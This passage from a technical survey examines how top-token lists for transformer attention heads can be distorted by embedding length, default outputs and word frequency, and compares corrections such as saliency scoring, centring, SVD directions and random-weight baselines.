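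In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 71% of the attention on average but made only 14% of the contribution. It still matters, since shrinking its vector towards zero made the model's predictions worse.

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), for example, still follows Kobayashi and colleagues in scoring each head by the average length of its output, ignoring direction. Even the full contribution measure has a drawback for anyone reading a top list. If most of a head's output is its default output, the tokens that supply the default get large contributions, even though other tokens would produce nearly the same output.

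### Pairs that a head makes similar

Another kind of list contains pairs of positions where a head's outputs are similar, whether or not the head attends from one to the other. In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) ran BERT on texts of 128 tokens and took the dot product of each head's outputs at every pair of positions. They used 20,000 texts to study where the strongest pairs were, and 1,000 to count the different tokens that the heads in a layer favoured.

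In a given text, the vast majority of each head's strongest pairs included one particular token, which usually differed from head to head. Halevi and colleagues interpret this as specialisation, with each head relating other tokens in the text to its own token.

Another possible explanation is that the researchers used dot products without scaling the vectors to equal length. They wanted the score to reflect size as well as direction, which is reasonable for finding influential vectors but makes the pairs hard to interpret. If one output is three times as long as the rest, its pairs get the same score with a third of the cosine, so one position can fill most of the list, just as a long row can in a token-pair matrix.

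One of their examples, from a text about airport policing, fits this explanation. For head 8 in the last layer, five of the eight pairs include the word "airport" at position 109. "Airport" also occurs at positions 1 and 117, but the list doesn't pair those two with each other. A head that linked mentions of airports would probably pair them, whereas a long vector at position 109 would produce the observed pattern. A year can enter a list in the same way. For head 7, "1974" appears in seven of the 18 pairs, with partners including "war", "act" and "minor". Halevi and colleagues don't report the vectors' lengths, so this explanation remains a guess.

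Repeated words could also contribute. A token that occurs eight times among 128 is in 12% of all possible pairs. That is well short of a vast majority, but copies of a word are also likely to have similar outputs. Two positions can also have similar outputs because both attend to the same comma, which often happens in BERT's last layers. The list would then contain two tokens that have little to do with the similarity.

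The fact that the heads favour different tokens also means little. If each of 12 heads picked one of 128 positions at random, they would pick 11.5 different positions on average.

The comparison between heads is stronger evidence. Head 8 matched identical tokens across the whole text, while the other heads in the last layer mostly paired tokens that were close together. All the heads were run on the same texts, so repetition in the texts can't explain why head 8 differs.

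### What HeadVis can separate

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that puts several records of the same head side by side. It shows the tokens that a head attends from and to most strongly on average, along with its attention in sample texts. Anthropic's *headvis* code also specifies a histogram of attention distances and draws its samples from ten levels of activation, so users can look beyond the most extreme cases. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announces pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, computed on the Pile, a large text collection.

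Ranking tokens by average attention removes the advantage that "the" gets from appearing often. It doesn't remove the effect of distance, but the histogram shows whether a head attends almost entirely to the previous token. Averages over only a few appearances are also unreliable.

HeadVis scores induction on ordinary text. It finds places where a token A occurs for a second time and averages the attention from there to the token that followed A the first time. Earlier researchers used repeated strings of random tokens instead. Ordinary text shows whether a head attends to the right token in practice, but the head may do so for reasons other than induction, such as the token being nearby or rare. The score also misses looser matches. For example, one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku does induction on a rhyme, attending from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream".

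Another head in that model shows that numerals in a list can reflect what a head does. Gurnee and colleagues had studied it as a head that measures line width. On ordinary text it also joins the pieces of long words and attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", because the tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two. Luger and colleagues took the token pairs for which the head's output vector was longest and plotted its queries, keys and outputs along their main directions of variation. The three behaviours formed separate clusters. They treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, since clusters can differ in ways that don't affect attention. The records also did not show that the head attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones. The researchers found this only when they varied the year in a fixed sentence.

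A third head's top tokens are mostly place names. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. The top-token list correctly shows that the head attends to places, but it would look the same if the head preferred cities in the right country.

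The same head also attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" earlier in a text about a trip to Zambia. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced that attention from 0.87 to 0.08, while replacing it with other African countries gave a median of 0.27. An earlier head had attended from the "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at the position of the "a". In a list of pairs, the "a" paired with "Ivory" would look like a common word included by chance.

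## Corrections to the list and how much they change it

A weight-based list isn't computed from text, so you can't correct it by comparing observed and expected counts. The available corrections change which source tokens enter the list, rescale or replace the vectors, or split the head into separate directions.

### Choosing the source tokens first

Dar and colleagues sorted the whole token-pair matrix and kept the highest entries. Elhelo and Geva choose the source tokens first. For each token $t$ in the vocabulary they compute a saliency score,

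$$S_t = \frac{|e_t W_{OV}|}{|e_t|}$$

which is the factor by which the head stretches or shrinks the token's embedding. They take the 30 tokens with the highest scores and list the five highest-scoring output tokens for each.

Dividing the length of a head's output by the length of the token's embedding deals with the first objection to plain lists, that a token can get in just because its embedding is long. Suppose the head turns one token's embedding of length 4 into an output of length 2, and another's embedding of length 2 into an output of length 1.6. The first token has the longer row in the token-pair matrix, but the second has the higher saliency, 0.8 against 0.5. The limit of five outputs per token deals with the second objection by preventing any single row from filling the list.

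The new lists share almost no pairs with the old ones. For the heads of GPT-2 xl, Elhelo and Geva report an average Jaccard similarity of 0.01 between the two. Jaccard similarity is the number of pairs in both lists divided by the number in either, so two lists of 150 pairs with this similarity would share about three.

Some of the difference comes from the design. If a plain list took 50 pairs from each of three rows, a saliency list that included the same three tokens could share at most 15 pairs with it, for a similarity of about 0.05. Exact matching also counts "under" with "regime" and "Under" with "regime" as different pairs. Nearly every entry depends on the choice of method, but the similarity figure doesn't measure which list describes the head better.

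Some evidence suggests that the saliency lists are readable. Elhelo and Geva had five graduate students check GPT-4o's descriptions of the lists for 272 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. In 80% of cases, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed, and in 87% of its mistakes it described a pattern that the students couldn't see. The students didn't judge plain lists, so the study doesn't measure how much the correction helped.

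Under the study's instructions, a list also counted as having a pattern if its output tokens were closely related; the example given was a head that maps every source token to numbers. A head whose default output happened to point towards numerals would pass this test, so the label "interpretable" in this study doesn't rule out an artefact.

Grouping the outputs by source token can make a list of numbers much more informative. For head 3 in layer 15 of Pythia 6.9B, "Roosevelt" leads to 1943, 1941 and 1936, "Confederate" leads to 1863, 1864 and 1861, and "Edison" leads to years around 1900. Without the source tokens, these outputs would look like the suspicious lists of years found elsewhere. A default output can't explain why the years match the names, because it adds the same scores to every row.

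Near-duplicates remain a problem. For head 11 in layer 16 of the same model, nine of the eleven source tokens printed as examples are forms of "week" or "month". Near-duplicates also take up places among the outputs, especially when the vocabulary is large. Llama-3.1 has 13 tokens for "water" and its translations, including "agua" and "Wasser", while GPT-2 has five. Elhelo and Geva therefore looked at the top 25 outputs in Llama-3.1 and the top 10 in the other models when they checked heads for known relations.

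### Distortions that the saliency score leaves in place

The score corrects only the choice of source tokens. Within each row, the ranking still uses the raw entries of $M$, so an output token with a long unembedding vector keeps its advantage.

Shared directions can also affect the score. Using the singular value decomposition of the OV matrix, with strengths $\sigma_i$ and input directions $a_i$, the squared saliency is

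$$S_t^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 \cos^2\theta_{t,i}$$

where $\theta_{t,i}$ is the angle between $e_t$ and $a_i$. Tokens score highest when their embeddings lie close to the head's strongest input directions. If the average embedding lies along one of those directions, most of the vocabulary gets a high score from the default output, and the top 30 may be just the tokens that most resemble the average.

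A simple variation scores each token by $|d_t W_{OV}| / |e_t|$, where $d_t$ is the embedding $e_t$ minus the average embedding. This measures how far the head's output for a token departs from its default output. Dividing by $|d_t|$ instead would be riskier, because a token close to the average has a very short $d_t$, and small chance variations in its direction could give it a high score.

Dividing by the embedding's length approximates the running model well in the first layer, where layer normalisation removes most differences in length. In later layers, a longer embedding can have a real advantage, which the saliency score also removes.

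Elhelo and Geva apply the score only to OV matrices. The years listed for head 12 in layer 19 of GPT-2 medium come from a QK list, so we can't use the score as it stands to tell whether they are an artefact. You could adapt the idea by choosing the query tokens whose scores vary most from key to key, then ranking the keys separately for each query. The length of $e_s W_{QK}$ would be a poor measure of this variation, because much of that length may come from a component that adds the same amount to every key's score, which the softmax cancels.

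### Measuring how narrow a head is

A list of 30 source tokens can't show whether the head treats them differently from the other 50,000. Elhelo and Geva therefore measure the skewness of the saliency scores over the whole vocabulary:

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{\text{average of }(S_t - \bar S)^3}{(\text{standard deviation of } S_t)^3}$$

Here $\bar S$ is the average saliency. Skewness is high when a few tokens score far above the rest. If 100 of 50,000 tokens shared one high score and the rest shared one low score, the skewness would be about 22. With 5,000 high-scoring tokens it would be about 2.7.

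In this example, skewness does not depend on the gap between the two scores. A head with saliencies of 1.00 and 1.01 has the same skewness as one with saliencies of 1 and 5, though the first hardly distinguishes between tokens. Skewness therefore needs to be read alongside the spread of the scores. Otherwise, a head that treats all tokens almost alike could appear to specialise in whichever tokens score slightly higher.

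Their other measure is the share of vocabulary tokens that are the highest-scoring output for at least one source token. They first scale the unembeddings to equal length, so that a few tokens with long unembeddings don't score highest for many source tokens. A head that always promotes one token has the smallest possible share. A head that maps every word to its capitalised form would have a share of about 25% in GPT-2 xl and 16% in Pythia 6.9B.

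In both models, skewness rises and then falls sharply in the early layers, then levels off. The share of distinct outputs generally falls with depth but rises slightly in the last layers. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early heads act on fewer inputs, while later heads map many inputs to a small set of outputs.

This may be right, since a head that maps words to their first letters needs only a few output tokens. But a large default output would also make the same few tokens come first in most rows, and scaling the unembeddings doesn't remove that default. Recomputing the share after subtracting the average embedding would help distinguish the two explanations. If a head then went from a handful of distinct outputs to thousands, the default output would have been responsible for the narrow list.

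### Rescaling the output tokens

Yamagiwa and colleagues correct the other side of the matrix. The formula behind their top-ten lists is

$$\text{score}(t) = \left|P\,\frac{u_t - \bar u}{|u_t - \bar u|}\right|$$

where $P$ projects a vector onto the 64-dimensional space that the head can write to, and $\bar u$ is the average unembedding. Before choosing this formula, they compared four ways of preparing the unembeddings in GPT-2 small: leaving them as they are, centring them, scaling them to equal length, and centring them before scaling.

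For each version, they calculated the rank correlation between the length of a token's unembedding and the length of its projection, using the centred length for the two versions with centring. The averages over the model's 144 heads were as follows:

| Preparation of the unembeddings | Heads' output weights | All weight types |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Centring | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Scaling to equal length | −0.40 | −0.39 |
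| Centring, then scaling | −0.16 | −0.15 |

Without scaling, the length of a token's unembedding vector largely decides its rank, as you would expect from the geometry. A random direction in 768 dimensions has about 0.29 of its length in any given 64-dimensional subspace, and this fraction typically varies by only about 8% between directions. A token whose unembedding is 20% longer than average can therefore easily outrank one that fits the head's subspace better. In GPT-2, tokens with long unembeddings tend to be rare in text.

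Scaling the vectors reverses the bias. The correlation is now negative, so tokens with short unembeddings, which tend to be common in GPT-2, have an advantage. Centring before scaling comes closest to removing the effect of length on average. The correlation for output weights still has a standard deviation of 0.19 across heads, so some heads probably favour long vectors considerably and others short ones.

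These correlations cover the whole vocabulary. They show the direction in which each choice changes a list, but the top ten tokens could change much more or much less than the averages suggest.

Yamagiwa and colleagues preferred the scaled versions because they considered tokens that the model seldom predicts less interpretable and wanted them to score low. Many of the longest unembeddings belong to glitch tokens like "SolidGoldMagikarp", which were so rare in training that the model never learned proper vectors for them. Moving these tokens down the list makes it easier to read, but it would also hide a head that really does write towards rare fragments. A more readable list is therefore weak evidence that the correction is right.

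They centred the vectors first to keep information about how probable each token is. They measured this with $b \cdot u_t$, the dot product of a token's unembedding with the bias of the final layer normalisation. This value follows word frequency, and in GPT-2 small it is more negative for longer unembeddings. If it falls roughly in proportion to length, dividing by length makes it nearly the same for every token. As this would predict, scaling alone almost destroyed the relationship between the original and rescaled values. The relationship stayed strong when they centred the vectors before scaling.

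So the version that best removes the effect of length keeps a frequency signal by design. This suits a study of what heads' output spaces contain, but a list can still have frequency effects when the lengths are equal.

Another advantage of projection onto the whole output space over the token-pair matrix is that it gives all 64 directions equal weight, so one strong direction can't dominate. But equal weight can also put a token at the top because of a direction that the head barely uses.

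### Replacing the embedding with the first layer's output

Heads after the first layer never receive a token's embedding alone, because earlier layers have added to it. You can partly account for these additions by passing every token's embedding through the first feed-forward layer and using the result in place of $E$.

When Elhelo and Geva scored heads on known relations, they passed the token embeddings through the first feed-forward layer in five of their six models. They also applied the layer normalisation that comes before it, so that the embeddings had the scale the layer normally receives. They left out this step for heads in the first layer, which run before the feed-forward layer, and for Llama-3.1 70B, where they got better results without it.

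They give no scores for the same model with and without the step, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They did compare the finished matrices with what heads wrote on short prompts such as "This is a document about England". For each head, they measured how often its matrix ranked the right capital highly and how often its output did. Across the heads of Pythia 12B, which used the step, the two scores correlated at 0.93 when each head could attend only to the country and 0.89 when it attended freely. For Llama-3.1 70B, which did not use the step, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.88.

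Both kinds of matrix can evidently predict a head's output well, but how well depends on the task. For copying in GPT-2 xl, the correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.65 when the heads could attend freely, so even a well-corrected list may describe only what a head does if it attends to the listed token.

Scores from the prepared embeddings of single tokens also predicted what heads did with names that the tokenizer had split, even though the first feed-forward layer can't combine the parts of such names. In 53 of 64 combinations of model, relation and attention setting, the correlation for split names was higher than for single tokens or no more than 0.05 below it.

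How faithful the replacement is depends on the model's design. In Pythia, the attention and feed-forward layers of each block run in parallel, so the first feed-forward layer takes only the embedding as input. In GPT-2 and Llama, its input also includes the output of the first attention layer, which depends on the surrounding text and which the correction omits.

A feed-forward layer with a bias also adds the same vector to every token, which changes the average embedding and therefore the default output. Subtracting the default output requires an average calculated after this layer.

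### Applying the final layer normalisation

Layer normalisation also stands between a head's output and the unembeddings. For a vector $x$ it computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\text{std}(x)} + b$$

where $g$ holds one learned weight for each component and $\odot$ multiplies component by component. Elhelo and Geva mention a variant, from work by Wang and colleagues, that applies this to each row vector $e_s W_{OV}$ before comparing it with the unembeddings.

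Using $g$ makes the list more faithful, because the model magnifies some components and shrinks others before it scores the vocabulary. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the order within a row, but it gives all the rows roughly the same scale. This stops long rows from filling a list of pairs, but it also removes the information about which source tokens produce a strong effect. The running model instead divides by the standard deviation of the complete final vector, to which the head has usually contributed only a small part.

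The bias $b$ is a more serious problem, because it adds $b \cdot u_t$ to the score of every output token in every row. In GPT-2 small, $b \cdot u_t$ is generally higher for common tokens than for rare ones, so the full formula could move common words up every list, even for a head whose output has no component along $b$. The model adds the bias only once, after all the heads have added their outputs, so it doesn't belong in any head's list. You can leave out $b$ and still keep $g$ and the subtraction of the mean.

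The same problem may affect the projection method. Yamagiwa and colleagues apply the final layer normalisation to a head's weights before finding the space those weights span. As written, their formula adds $b$ to each of the 64 columns, so the average of the columns points partly along $b$. The head's space could therefore include some of the frequency direction even if the head doesn't write in that direction. The size of this effect depends on the length of $b$ relative to the normalised columns, and repeating the projection without $b$ would measure it.

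### Reading one direction at a time

You can make a separate list for each direction in the singular value decomposition instead of ranking tokens by the head's whole output. List $i$ ranks output tokens by $b_i \cdot u_t$ and source tokens by $e_s \cdot a_i$, where $b_i$ is the output direction paired with $a_i$. A strong direction that would fill every row of the token-pair matrix then fills only its own list.

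Both ends of each list matter, because changing the signs of $a_i$ and $b_i$ together leaves the head unchanged. Source tokens at the positive or negative end promote the output tokens at the same end. In GPT-2 medium, the first direction of an OV matrix often has very common words at one end and very rare tokens at the other, while the next few directions have clearer themes. A reader who saw only the first list could dismiss the whole head as a frequency artefact.

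Directions of nearly equal strength aren't reliable one by one. If $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2$, you can rotate both pairs by any angle $\varphi$,

$$a_1' = a_1\cos\varphi + a_2\sin\varphi, \qquad a_2' = -a_1\sin\varphi + a_2\cos\varphi$$

and do the same to $b_1$ and $b_2$, without changing the matrix. One choice might give a list of years and a list of place names, while another gives two lists that mix them. When the strengths are merely close, a small change in the weights can have much the same effect.

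The strength $\sigma_i$ is also a poor guide to which lists matter, because a direction's effect on the token-pair matrix depends on the vocabulary too. Multiplying $\sigma_i$ by the spread of $e_s \cdot a_i$ and the spread of $b_i \cdot u_t$ gives a better estimate of how much each direction distinguishes between pairs.

Even a clean list may not match anything the model uses as a unit. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, examined when such a match should occur, using QK matrices. They trained a small model to represent 20 features in 10 dimensions, with an attention head that had to respond when one particular feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, the head had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors matched the two features. The result also held for 20 pairs of features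 among 100, in 50 dimensions.

They proved that the match is exact for a single pair if the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if the features overlap only a little. Token embeddings in trained models are not evenly spread, and Franco and colleagues warn that some singular directions in real models may follow directions that many features share. A list of very common words is a likely sign of such a shared direction.

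No one knows the true features of a real model in advance, so they tested a prediction instead. If directions match features, a few directions should explain why a head attends to one token more than to the others. They split the difference in attention scores by direction:

$$\sum_i \sigma_i\,(r \cdot a_i)\;\bigl(b_i \cdot (x_j - \bar x)\bigr)$$

Here $r$ and $x_j$ are the vectors at the query position and the attended position, and $\bar x$ is the average of the vectors at the other positions. The heads tested were from Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had linked them to a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something.

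In Pythia, one to four directions were typically enough to reach the whole difference. This count makes the difference look somewhat more concentrated than it is, because some terms are negative. If the terms were 5, 5, 5 and −10, the total would be 5 and a single direction would be enough. But a few directions also dominated on a separate measure that ignores the signs. The effect disappeared when Franco and colleagues rotated the directions at random while keeping their strengths. This is good evidence that the particular directions matter, at least for heads with a known role in this task.

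The largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. One likely reason is that subtracting $\bar x$ removes whatever all the positions have in common. A direction with a large singular value that picks up only a shared component then contributes nothing, though it might dominate a list made from the vocabulary. Anyone who reads only the first few directions of a QK matrix could therefore miss the ones that determine where the head attends.

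*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) chooses directions by their effect on a task. It gives every direction in every head and feed-forward layer a weight between 0 and 1, then trains these weights to keep the model's predictions close to the original while switching off as many directions as possible. Few directions remained, and heads that researchers had described as only copying names combined several functions. In a task about pronouns, changing the strength of certain directions shifted the prediction between "he" and "she".

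This finds directions that matter even if their singular values are small, but the selection holds only for the chosen task. Ahmad and colleagues say that some directions remain hard to interpret. Before decomposing each head's matrix, their method includes the head's biases in it as the response to an extra input that always equals 1. A large bias could then make up much of a leading direction, and that direction's token list would show something the head writes whichever token it reads.

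The corrections address different distortions, and several of them can be combined.

| Correction | Distortion removed | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Choose source tokens by saliency | Long embeddings, and a few rows filling the list | Keeps the default output, and can exaggerate tiny differences between tokens |
| Subtract the average embedding | Default output | Hides part of what the head really writes |
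| Scale unembeddings to equal length | Advantage of long unembeddings | Favours short ones in GPT-2, and no longer ranks tokens by the effect on their scores |
| Centre unembeddings, then scale | Most of the effect of length | Keeps the frequency direction |
| Project onto the head's output space | One strong direction dominating the list | Loses the sign, and counts directions that the head barely uses |
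| Pass embeddings through the first feed-forward layer | Mismatch between embeddings and what later heads read | Leaves out the effect of context, and gave worse results in Llama-3.1 70B |
| Apply the final layer normalisation | Missing component weights, and long rows | The bias can add common words to every row |
| Read singular directions separately | One strong direction filling every row | Can mix directions of similar strength, or follow a direction that most tokens share |

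## Comparison with chance

Even a corrected list can contain a pattern by chance. GPT-2's vocabulary has hundreds of numerals and many near-duplicate words, so a head with random weights could produce a list of years. To estimate how often this happens, you can make the same list for many randomly weighted heads, or shuffle the tokens, and count how many of the resulting lists contain a similar pattern.

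*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper argues that researchers should also run their methods on randomised networks, and that each way of randomising answers a different question.

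### What to hold fixed

For a list of token pairs, the baseline should keep the model's real embeddings, unembeddings and vocabulary, and replace only $W_{OV}$. Suppose the replacement has independent normal entries with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A short calculation then gives the spread of each score and the correlation between any two scores:

$$\text{sd}(M_{s,t}) = \sigma\,|e_s|\,|u_t|, \qquad \text{corr}(M_{s,t},\,M_{s',t'}) = \cos(e_s, e_{s'})\,\cos(u_t, u_{t'})$$

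A random head applied to the model's real embeddings favours tokens with long vectors and tends to list similar tokens together. If the unembeddings of "1990" and "1991" have a cosine of 0.8, their scores within a row have a correlation of 0.8 across random heads. If the embeddings were random too, both effects would mostly disappear, and almost any trained head's list would look unusual by comparison.

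The scale of the weights doesn't affect the order of a single list, because doubling $W_{OV}$ doubles every score. It does matter when you compare the sizes of scores or run the model. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), a study of attention in protein models, tried a model with random weights as a baseline, but none of the random model's attention weights exceeded the threshold used in the analysis. This showed that strong attention doesn't arise by chance, but not whether the links between strong attention and protein structure arise by chance. The researchers instead shuffled the trained model's attention weights among the positions in each sequence, which kept the sizes of the weights the same.

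A baseline that combines the real embeddings with a random head keeps the embeddings' frequency direction. But the random head has no learned tendency to write along it, so you need a separate comparison between equally common tokens.

### Random heads and known relations

Elhelo and Geva used random matrices to check their scores for known relations, such as country to capital. They counted a head as implementing a relation if the right token was among its top outputs (usually the top 10) for at least 15% of the known pairs. They worried that a head might pass such a low threshold because of similarities between embeddings rather than anything in the head itself.

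The baseline for each layer was a set of random matrices, one per head. Each was the full size of $W_{OV}$, and its entries were normally distributed with the mean and standard deviation of the layer's trained matrices. None passed for any relation in Phi-2, the two Pythia models or the two Llama-3.1 models. In GPT-2 xl, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. If these matrices are a fair baseline, chance explains only about 2% of the trained heads that passed in GPT-2 xl.

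This is strong evidence against embedding similarity alone as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out a default output, where a head promotes the same tokens whatever its input. The GPT-2 dataset has 43 pairs of countries and capitals, so a head that always promoted the same ten capitals would be right for 10 of the 43, or 23%, and would pass. The problem is worse for the relation from nouns to pronouns, which has only a few answers, such as "she", "he", "it" and "they". A head that always promoted pronouns could score close to 100%. Random matrices seldom have a default output that includes so many correct answers, but trained heads might.

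You could check for this by shuffling the answers, so that each country gets another country's capital. The head with ten fixed capitals would still score 23%, but the score of a head that matched countries to capitals should fall sharply.

The test also covered only relations that Elhelo and Geva had chosen in advance. Someone reading an open list can notice any theme, such as years, sports or words beginning with R, so the chance of finding one is much higher. Elhelo and Geva did not report what open lists from the random matrices looked like.

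### What random matrices lack

A full-size random matrix understates how specialised an untrained attention head can look by chance, because its rank is too high. In GPT-2 xl, such a matrix has rank 1,600, while a trained head reads and writes through 64 dimensions, so its $W_{OV}$ has rank at most 64. The saliency score of Elhelo and Geva measures how much a head stretches each token's embedding. By a rough calculation, this score varies by about 2% between unrelated tokens in a full-rank random matrix and by about 9% in a random head of rank 64. The top 30 of 50,000 tokens would score at least 6% above average in the full-rank matrix and almost 30% above average in the rank-64 head.

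Trained weights also have stronger directions than random ones. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama with the range that theory predicts for random matrices. The query, key and value matrices had singular values well above this range, and the corresponding directions often lined up with the main directions of variation in the layer's input. The singular values of the attention output matrices mostly stayed within the range.

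One or two directions don't usually dominate a head's weights. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) reports that in three models with 128-dimensional heads, the typical QK matrix needed 66 to 75 directions to capture most of its variance. A random matrix's lack of alignment with the embeddings probably matters more for top-token lists than its lack of dominant directions. A trained head may strongly amplify a direction that most tokens share, while a random matrix has no tendency to do so.

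Other replacements for $W_{OV}$ keep more of the trained head. All of those below use the model's real embeddings and unembeddings.

| Replacement | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size random matrix | Scale | Rank, strong directions, default output |
| Product of two thin random matrices | Scale, rank | Strong directions, default output |
| Trained matrix, randomly rotated on both sides | Scale, rank, strengths of directions | Alignment with embeddings, default output |
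| Trained matrix, rotated on the input side with the average embedding fixed | Scale, rank, strengths, output directions, default output | Most of the response to particular tokens |

Elhelo and Geva used the full-size random matrix. Franco and colleagues did something similar to the two-sided rotation in their work on QK matrices. The one-sided rotation would be the most useful for a suspicious list of numbers. If $R$ is a random rotation that leaves the average embedding $\bar e$ unchanged, then

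$$e_s\,R\,W_{OV}\,u_t = \bar e\,W_{OV}\,u_t + d_s\,R\,W_{OV}\,u_t$$

where $d_s = e_s - \bar e$. The default output stays exactly the same, but the rotation scrambles the differences between source tokens. If numerals still fill the list after most such rotations, they don't depend on which tokens the head reads.

### Chance scores for projection lists

Yamagiwa and colleagues derived a chance level for the overlap between two heads' spaces, but not for the heads' token lists, which rank tokens by the projected length of their unembeddings. The figures below are calculated rather than taken from published measurements.

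Take a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions and project it onto a subspace with $k$ dimensions. Its squared length after projection has

$$\text{mean} = \frac{k}{d}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{2k(d-k)}{d^2(d+2)}}$$

For a head in GPT-2 small, $k = 64$ and $d = 768$, so the squared length expected by chance has a mean of about 0.083 and a standard deviation of about 0.014. The published score is the length itself, and its chance average is about 0.29.

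A top-ten list shows only the highest-scoring of 50,257 tokens. If the tokens were independent random vectors, the greatest squared length in a head would typically be about 0.15, more than four standard deviations above the mean. The top ten lengths would range from about 0.37 to 0.39, and the greatest length across all 144 heads would be about 0.41. Every head would therefore have several scores around 0.38 by chance, even though the average is 0.29.

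Real tokens aren't independent. If the vocabulary behaved like 5,000 tight clusters instead of 50,257 separate vectors, the best length by chance would fall to about 0.37, but the top ten might all come from one cluster. A random subspace could then have a top ten made up entirely of years or of place names, an obvious theme, even though the scores would be no higher than chance.

Random subspaces, used with the real unembeddings, show how often a list of numerals arises by chance. You could draw 1,000 random 64-dimensional subspaces, make a top-ten list for each, and count the lists that are mostly numerals. If there were 200, a similar list from a trained head would be weak evidence about what the head does. If there were only one, the trained head's list would be hard to dismiss as chance, although the head might still write towards numerals as part of its default output.

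Yamagiwa and colleagues often found lists of numbers for induction heads, and these lists need careful interpretation even after a comparison with chance. They also found that heads with the same function tend to have overlapping spaces, so several induction heads with numbers in their lists don't count as several independent findings.

For two random heads, the paper's formula predicts an overlap of about 5.33 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. In the trained model, even the pairing of weight types closest to this prediction had a noticeably different spread. The paper therefore advises caution in using the formula for significance tests and recommends a baseline built from the observed weights.

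### When people and models see a pattern

Elhelo and Geva had human annotators check 272 head lists. For about 54 of them, GPT-4o was wrong about whether a pattern existed, and in about 47 of those cases it reported a pattern where the annotators saw none. It found a pattern in 95% of the lists where the annotators saw one. These figures imply that about half of the lists had no visible pattern, and that GPT-4o described one for about a third of those.

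A description from GPT-4o is weak evidence that a list has a theme, but an answer of "unclear" is more reliable. Human checking removes many of the invented patterns but not the artefacts, because the annotators' rules counted a list whose outputs were all numbers as having a pattern. The pattern had to be apparent for at least 20 of a list's 30 source tokens, but a default output that favours numerals could easily meet this threshold because it affects every row. The study tested only whether descriptions matched lists, so its 80% agreement rate doesn't measure how many of the patterns came from the way the lists were made.

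Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, show that readable descriptions can mislead without a random baseline. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal vectors into many components, only a few of which are active at once. A language model described the text that activated each component, and the researchers tested how well the description identified activating tokens in other examples.

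"Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers" scores automated descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents in trained Pythia models and in versions with random weights that have the same mean and variance. One random version kept the trained embeddings and another randomised those too. In Pythia-6.9B, the descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained one. The gap was larger in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave a token a new random embedding each time it occurred.

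The components from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. A description such as "the word 'of'" could therefore be accurate without showing anything the model had learned. In the trained models, components in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues didn't study attention heads, so the size of the problem could be quite different for the heads' top-token lists.

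The equivalent test for heads would give the same annotators a mix of lists from trained and random heads, without telling them which is which. If they found patterns in 70% of the trained lists and 10% of the random ones, chance would not explain most of the patterns. If they found patterns in 50% of the random lists, the 70% would be much less impressive.

### Copying rare and common words

Frequency can also make models seem to use different mechanisms for common and rare words when they don't. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues) tests this with a simple copying task. The model reads five words followed by a target word and ten unrelated words. It then reads the first five words again and has to predict the target.

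The researchers used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and chose words from four frequency bands. To isolate the effect of frequency, they used only lowercase whole words and matched the distribution of word lengths across bands, which left 703 words in each band. For a fifth condition, they drew words from all the bands according to their frequency.

For each condition, they searched for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components that is enough to do the task. The search removes a connection if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the output. They repeated the search with three different samples of words, which gave 75 circuits across five models and five conditions.

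Circuits from different frequency bands differed only slightly more than circuits from different samples of the same band. In the largest model, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within a band. Across the five models, the gap between these two figures was 0.013 to 0.032. The gap was statistically reliable in every model, but most of the variation had nothing to do with frequency, so the low similarity between bands is not good evidence of separate machinery for rare and common words.

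The differences also had little effect on function. When the researchers added the connections found only for one band to the core of connections common to all conditions, accuracy on the other bands improved by 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In the four larger models, connections shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in accuracy between the common core and the full circuits. When the researchers swapped internal vectors between prompts from different bands in those models, the answer followed the swapped-in vector at least 94% of the time.

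A negative result like this could mean that the method can't detect real specialisation. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules and confirmed that six of them used different components for each rule. The method detected the difference in those six. It could still miss effects below about 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, and it didn't examine separate features inside a component.

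The experiment doesn't test top lists directly, but its comparison within bands applies to them. A list gathered from texts with rare words may share few entries with one gathered from texts with common words. This is evidence of two functions only if the lists differ more than two lists from the same kind of text do.

### A frequency-matched shuffle

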